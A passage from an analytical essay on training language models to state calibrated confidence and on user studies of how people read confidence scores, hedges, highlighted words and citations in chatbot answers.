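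They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need information from two paragraphs. They then compared several sources of confidence on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
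| Ordinary training, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, answer probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, simple probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary training, second model as classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The probabilities of its answer tokens still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well on HotpotQA, so the model had information that its statements didn't convey. With the calibration reward, its stated confidence became informative too, and accuracy was only slightly lower (62.1% against 63.0%).

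The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.21). When the model answered the same unfamiliar question several times, its confidences in incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%, as if it were 80% sure of 1908 and 70% sure of 1911.

Part of the improvement came from making the model write about its uncertainty before giving a number. Without that step, the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere. Adding the same step to the ordinarily trained model helped only a little, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

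### Training models to meet a target

Users may want a model to be more cautious about a prescription than about a pub quiz question. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow whatever confidence target $t$ the prompt gives, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors. An earlier team had tried this, but their model behaved the same at every target. Others had suggested that one model might not have the capacity to follow every target.

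He and colleagues found a simpler explanation. The usual training algorithm samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and the other half decline to answer. At a target of 0.5 their rewards are −1 and 0, and at a target of 0.9 they are −9 and 0. After the division, the rewards in both cases become −1 and +1, so the difference in penalty disappears. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so most of the information about the target never reached the model.

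Leaving out the division preserves the difference, but the large penalties at high targets dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 during training. This factor shrinks rewards most at high targets, but it is the same for right and wrong answers, so answering still raises the expected reward only when the model's confidence is above $t$.

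The method partly worked. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that a model with 4 billion parameters declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to about 81%. If these averages held for every benchmark, wrong answers would fall from about 26 to 10 per 100 questions, and right answers from about 55 to 41.

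At a target of 0.9, nearly one answer in five was still wrong, when at most one in ten should have been. The model responded to the incentives that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends, but it still overestimated its chances of being right. He et al. say that the rule guarantees the target only if the model follows it exactly and its uncertainty matches its real chance of being right. The model was also small and was tested partly on subjects it wasn't trained on, so a larger one may come closer.

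These results are consistent with both the incentive argument and the weaker structural one. Changing the reward removed many errors, which would be impossible if models had no usable internal signal of their ignorance. The remaining errors are probably those where that signal is misleading, and no penalty can fix them unless training also improves the signal.

### Unsure, thinly supported or inferred

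A careful expert qualifies claims in different ways, each of which can apply without the others. "I am unsure" means that the claim may well be wrong. "The evidence is thin" means that little evidence supports the claim, however probable it looks. "I am inferring this" means that no source states the claim and the speaker has worked it out.

| Claim | Unsure | Thin evidence | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
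| The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890. | No | No | No |
| A coin known to be fair will land heads. | Yes | No | No |
| Agnes Thorley was born on 9 May 1843, according to one reliable register. | No | Yes | No |
| The sum of two nine-digit numbers that nobody has added before | No | No | Yes |
| The drug works in patients unlike those in the trial. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Training has mostly aimed to make models say when they are unsure. The rewards used by Damani and colleagues and by He and colleagues depend only on whether the answer was right and on the model's stated confidence or its decision to decline. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, these rewards favor the same response whether the question is well studied or the answer rests on one doubtful page. Damani and colleagues mention in a footnote that their theory doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

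Their HotpotQA training came closest to teaching a model to say "the evidence is thin". They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question and varied whether these included both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. A model can learn from this to lower its confidence when something is missing. But it earns the same reward whether or not it mentions what is missing, so a reader may see only a lower confidence score. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models to answer from supplied documents or say "I don't know", and sorts responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. An "I don't know" from such a model could mean that the documents lacked the answer or that the model failed to find it.

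At least one study, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), uses a language model as a judge to separate replies that call a question unanswerable for lack of information from other refusals. The judge does not check whether the information is insufficient, so a reply that wrongly cites missing information gets the same label as one that cites it correctly.

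None of these methods rewards a model for saying "I am inferring this". Training a model to say so may be easiest when the evidence is in its context, because an entailment check can label each claim as stated in a source, derivable from several sources, or neither. The reward could then depend on whether the model's wording matches the label. Thin evidence is harder to label for facts stored in the weights, since few developers publish the training text that would show how many independent sources a fact had. The coin experiments described earlier also suggest that some models don't keep track of how much evidence a fact had.

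Most of this training also treats a whole reply as a single answer, but an honest reply often needs to state what the model knows and admit what it doesn't. Karpowicz gives the example of a model that has learned that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but not how the talks ended. It could decline to answer, invent a tariff cut of 15%, or write that the countries were negotiating but that it doesn't know the outcome. The last is the most useful honest reply. A scoring scheme that recognizes only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would probably count it as an abstention, so the model would get no credit for the part it got right.

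## What readers see and what they do with it

Suppose a chatbot writes that Agnes Thorley was born on 9 May 1843 and was 46 when the Forth Bridge opened. The system may have information showing that many sources give the bridge's opening date, a single parish register gives her birthday, and no source gives her age, which the model calculated from the two dates. Little of this information usually reaches the reader, because some is lost at each step.

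| Step | What remains | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the system | Many sources for the bridge, one for the birthday, an inference for the age | – |
| One score for the sentence | 0.85 | Which part is doubtful, and why |
| A label on the screen | "High confidence" | The difference between 0.85 and 0.99 |
| The reader's interpretation | "The chatbot has checked this" | What the score measured |

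A single score can mislead even when it is accurate as an average. Zhang and colleagues give an example sentence about Marie Curie in which only the year is wrong. The uncertainty score for the whole sentence is 0.52, which suggests that a reader should be moderately suspicious of everything in it.

Turning the score into a label also loses information. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.75, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.5. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six correct-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. If the interface shows "high" for anything above 0.7 and "low" otherwise, one of the wrong answers ties with all three correct ones, and AUROC drops to 0.75.

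### What people take a percentage to mean

A percentage avoids the rounding, but people disagree about what it is a percentage of. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chat about a drug's side effects. One version had "85%" under one answer and "30%" under another.

Some participants took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so the user wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

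These readings imply very different numbers of errors in a long answer. Suppose an answer contains ten claims and the screen shows 85%. If that is the chance that the whole answer is right, the answer most likely contains no errors. If it is the share of claims that are right, the reader should expect one or two errors. If each claim independently has an 85% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 20% of the time. If 85% is the share of the answer taken from the source, the reader still can't tell how many claims are right, because the source may be wrong and the other 15% may be sound inference.

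Eight young people are too few to show how common each reading is. Most of them preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, which is a little worrying given how much they disagreed about what the numbers meant. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what the score represents and how the system arrived at it. An interface could show "85% chance that this date is right" next to the date.

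### What people think models know

If a chatbot shows no confidence score, readers have to judge from the prose how confident it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also computed each model's own confidence from its token probabilities, which participants did not see.

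Steyvers and colleagues describe two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how well people's estimates match a model's accuracy and how well the model's own confidence does. People's estimates were much further off, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they expected too many correct answers. The discrimination gap is the same comparison for telling right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC:

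| Model answering | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The size of the calibration gap depends partly on the questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone used to asking a chatbot easier questions would look overconfident on this set. Question difficulty explains the discrimination gap less well, because a reader who expects too much of every answer can still rank the answers correctly, and the participants mostly couldn't.

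In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Readers were most confident in answers that began with "I am sure", less confident in those with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those with "I am not sure". Readers were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them spot errors. Their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations, compared with 0.57 when they saw only a sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". This suggests that a chatbot could make the invented date for the Tannery Footbridge more believable by adding a paragraph about how workers built it.

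The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which it happened to match, such as when a reader saw "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. Both gaps were smaller in this subset than with the models' ordinary explanations. This is encouraging, but it is a simulation. No participant saw a full series of answers with matched wording, so nobody had the chance to learn that the hedges reflected the model's confidence.

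A UC Irvine news story about the study reports Steyvers's view that these tools "can be trained" to help users gauge uncertainty. That goes a bit further than the experiment, in which the researchers changed the prompts and didn't train a model.

Better estimates also didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change this. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a way to find a better one, such as a search or a knowledgeable friend.

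### How people respond to hedges

Small changes of wording can have large effects. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), measured how often people relied on an answer that came with a given phrase, in what Steyvers and colleagues describe as a simulated trivia task. These are some of the results:

| Wording | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
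| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so I wouldn't read much into the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure". The drop at the top of the table is too large to be noise. Models also tend to use hedges from that part of the table. Zhou and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" 2,338 times in chat models' answers and "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times.

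Relying on an answer is a yes-or-no decision, so a reliance rate of 4% doesn't mean people think the answer has a 4% chance of being right. A sensible person with another option may reject an answer that has a 40% chance. But if nearly everyone ignores whatever follows "I'm not sure", the phrase doesn't help them tell a decent guess from a wild one.

The effect of a hedge may also depend on whether it is about the chatbot or the subject. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. One possible explanation is that readers took the second phrase to mean that experts disagree, and still assumed that the chatbot had reported the matter correctly.

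A hedge can add a false claim. For one experiment, Warren and colleagues wrote a low-confidence version of an answer that applied Newton's second law to a moving block. It included a warning that there "may be disagreement in the math world" about the approach. No such disagreement exists over the correct version of that answer, however unsure a model might be. A hedge should make clear when the doubt comes from the model's own lack of knowledge.

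### An experiment with 5,151 people

That experiment compared several ways of showing confidence and sources. Each participant looked at one screenshot of a chat about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was correct for some participants and wrong for others. Under it, they saw one of five indicators:

- a small label reading high or low confidence
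- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence in the answer about how far the sources agreed

A control group saw only the answer. Everyone then rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales.

People could barely tell the correct answers from the wrong ones, even though one of the wrong answers multiplied force by mass where it should have divided. They rated the correct answers 3.78 for accuracy on average and the wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, this difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55.

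The confidence indicators had an effect of almost the same size. Among participants who saw one, the average rating was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low confidence, a difference of only 0.15 points. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to whether the answer was right, so a meaningless label influenced people about as much as correctness did, though both effects were small.

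Differences between the types of indicator were also small. The plain confidence label earned the most trust, closely followed by the source icons, and the percentage earned the least. I don't think this counts against percentages, because 85% implies that the answer could be wrong in a way that "high confidence" does not. Some participants were looking at wrong answers, so a display that earned less trust wasn't necessarily worse.

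The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked them to rate the chatbot again. The differences between indicators were no longer statistically significant, and trust now depended heavily on whether the answer had been correct. This doesn't count much against the indicators, because readers need them mainly when they don't yet know whether an answer is right. It would have been more useful to learn whether people avoided acting on the wrong answers, but the researchers didn't ask them to act on any answers.

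A chatbot might keep some of its users' trust by warning them about an answer that turns out to be wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.41 points after a low-confidence indicator and by 0.57 after a high-confidence one. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and therefore recommend cautious indicators. But high-confidence answers also started with better ratings, which may explain part of the larger fall.

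Each person saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn whether the indicator was reliable. With daily use, people might learn to give a good indicator more weight and to ignore a poor one. Testing this would take repeated use over weeks, with confidence scores that predict errors.

### Marks on words and on steps

A single score can hide which part of an answer is doubtful, so marking the parts separately seems better. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. The model was right on four and wrong on the rest. Participants could open links in the answers and search the web before deciding.

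All four groups saw the same answers, but the display of uncertainty differed. One group saw none, and another saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that broke the reasoning into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The last group saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

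| Display | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One score | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. They accepted 89% of its correct answers, up from 83% without any display, and 57% of its wrong ones, up from 52%. Because half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and none of the displays had a significant effect on accuracy. If the model had been right nine times in ten, the same acceptance rates would have raised accuracy from about 79% to about 84%. The flat accuracy in this experiment therefore shows only that word-level marks made people more accepting without making them noticeably better at spotting errors, not that the marks are useless.

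The evidence for the increase in agreement isn't very strong. The increase only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested about ten outcomes for each of the three displays. Among about thirty such comparisons, one or two would reach this level by chance.

With the diagram of reasoning steps, by contrast, people opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that readers treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. One participant said the tool had already summarized all the key information.

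I think their figures allow a more hopeful reading. With the diagram, people searched the web on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong but only 16% of those it got right. Without a display, they searched on 34% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The diagram may therefore have mostly reduced unnecessary searches, which would be a good result if it also held for links and in larger samples. The diagram still didn't lead to more correct answers, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle even with a search.

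The experiment also can't isolate the effect of marking smaller units, because the displays used different kinds of scores. The red shading came from token probabilities, which partly reflect how many ways there are to phrase something. The other displays used numbers the model stated, and the diagram added arguments for and against the answer. The researchers argue that each level of detail calls for its own method in practice. That is reasonable, but a better score for individual claims might have produced a different result.

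### Explaining what to check

Marking doubtful text shows readers where to look, but they may still not know what is wrong. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that lists the most doubtful parts of a long answer in order of priority. Selecting one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it, for instance with a web search or a follow-up question.

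In a test of U-Lens, 18 people aged 18 to 26 had to check a chatbot's answers before passing them to a teammate, and could make only five checks per answer. Each person used U-Lens for one answer and, for another, a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. On average, they used 1.75 of their five checks on text without errors when they had the labels, and 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished in 22 minutes with U-Lens, compared with 29 with the labels.

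Participants judged 72.5% of the checked items correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the plain labels, but with so few people this difference wasn't significant. So there is decent evidence that U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but weaker evidence that it helped them reach the right verdict. One participant said of the plain labels, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?"

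Thirteen participants said U-Lens also drew their attention to facts they would normally have assumed to be correct, such as where somebody was born.

### Text without marks

Marking some of the text may lead readers to stop checking the rest. One participant in Mei and colleagues' study said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence", and another admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. The study didn't count how many errors people missed in unmarked text. The same reaction could help explain why shading a few words made people agree with the AI more often, since most of the answer still looked free of problems.

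A detector that checks whether a model's repeated answers agree will miss errors that the model makes every time. For example, if 50 of 1,000 claims are false and the model repeats 25 of those whenever someone asks, the detector would flag none of the 25. It might flag 20 of the other 25 false claims, along with 190 true ones.

| Reader's strategy | Errors found | Repeated errors found |
|---|---|---|
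| Check the 210 flagged claims | 20 | 0 |
| Check 210 claims at random | about 10 | about 5 |

With the marks, the reader finds twice as many errors for the same effort. But this reader never checks the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, because it is unmarked. Of the 790 unmarked claims, 30 (3.8%) are false, compared with 5% of all claims before the detector ran. The unmarked text is therefore slightly more reliable than the answer as a whole, but far from verified.

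An interface can reduce the problem by giving every claim a visible status, including "not checked". Hyo Jin Do and colleagues (2025), cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighted text according to how factual it was likely to be. Readers found the highlighted answers easier to validate than plain text and trusted them more. Higher trust alone doesn't show whether they trusted the right parts more, which is the important question. In a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, also cited by Warren and colleagues, marking only the doubtful parts made people rely less on wrong output but also reject more of the correct output.

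### Whether people open the sources

To use a citation, readers have to read the source, though they don't have to interpret a score. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 96% said they verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Looking for information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common.

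People may check sources less often than they say they do in surveys. One interviewee said they would click on a source but probably wouldn't check the information if they were in a rush. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, people without an uncertainty display opened a link on 56% of questions. They were being paid to answer difficult medical questions, and they had the links and a search box in front of them. I expect the rate to be lower when someone casually asks when a bridge opened.

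A citation can affect readers who never open it. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources got better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though some still relied on it too much. The added confidence is worrying because the earlier audit by Amani and colleagues found that the citation right after a claim supported it less than half the time, so the presence of a citation is little evidence that the claim is supported.

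Placing evidence closer to the claim seems to help readers. Warren and colleagues cite other research in which people engaged more with evidence in a drop-down box than with links to outside pages. Their own interviewees also wanted short excerpts showing exactly which passage the chatbot had used. An excerpt is easier to check than a full page, but it can leave out limits on a study's findings, such as the dose or duration studied.

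*PaperTrail* (2026) describes such an interface for questions about scientific papers. It splits an answer into claims and shows the matching evidence for each one in a side panel. Its designers compared it with ordinary source highlights in a study of 26 people in research-oriented jobs, who had to combine findings from several papers and then review a paper critically. The second task is a good choice because a critical reader has to notice where a claim goes beyond its evidence.

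### What current chatbots show

Most of these displays exist only in research. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, warnings that the system can make mistakes are everywhere on the major chatbots. The same warning appears whether the question is about the Forth Bridge or the Tannery Footbridge, so as a detector of unsupported claims it has an AUROC of 0.5. It can still remind people to check answers, but it doesn't help them choose which ones.

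Warren and colleagues give ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of products that also show citations or links. Citations and links at least differ from claim to claim. But a link shows only that the system has attached a page to the claim, and the reader has to check whether the page supports it.

A page on Google's safety site describes a Gemini feature called Double-check, which runs a Google search on a finished answer. A user who taps the Google icon can see which statements the search results support and which they contradict. The page predates the current version of Gemini, so it isn't good evidence of what users see in late 2026.

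The design improves on a confidence score because it applies to individual statements and because "contradicted on the web" is hard to misread. However, the user has to ask for the check. Someone who already doubts the Tannery Footbridge's opening date may tap the icon, but the fluent answer gives most people no reason to. The feature could also corroborate the Great Wall myth, since so many pages repeat it.

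Companies that build their own chatbots can add support scores or highlighting, but some of the signals these rely on have become harder to get. For example, they couldn't reproduce Villavicencio and colleagues' red shading on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI tells developers not to request the model's token probabilities. Losing that display may not matter much, given how it performed, but the restriction also rules out better displays based on the same probabilities.

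### A mark for inference

None of these experiments explicitly marked for readers what a source states and what the model inferred. The closest designs do this only in part. *PaperTrail* matches claims to evidence, so a reader could work out whether the source states a claim. Villavicencio and colleagues' diagram separates a conclusion from the arguments behind it, but its scores show how sure the model is of each part, not where that part came from. Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked seeing which words came from the source, but marking only those words would leave inference and invention mixed together in the rest.

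For the sentence about Agnes Thorley, such a mark might read "stated in one parish register" beside her birthday and "calculated from two dates" beside her age. The reader would then know to look for a second record of the birth and to check the subtraction, which they couldn't learn from a confidence score of 0.85.

Readers could misread the mark in at least two ways. They might take "inferred" to mean "unsure" and distrust a correct sum. They might also take "stated in the source" to mean "true" and accept the Great Wall myth because a web page says it. The interviews about percentages suggest that designers shouldn't assume readers will understand either label as intended.

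A useful experiment would therefore need sound inferences, such as sums, along with unsound inferences from good sources and accurate reports of bad sources. One group would see ordinary citations and another would see the marks, and both could check only a limited number of claims, as in Mei and colleagues' study. If the marks worked, readers would skip the sums and check the doubtful inferences and single-source claims. If readers trusted every inference less, the marks would be no more useful than a general statement of uncertainty.
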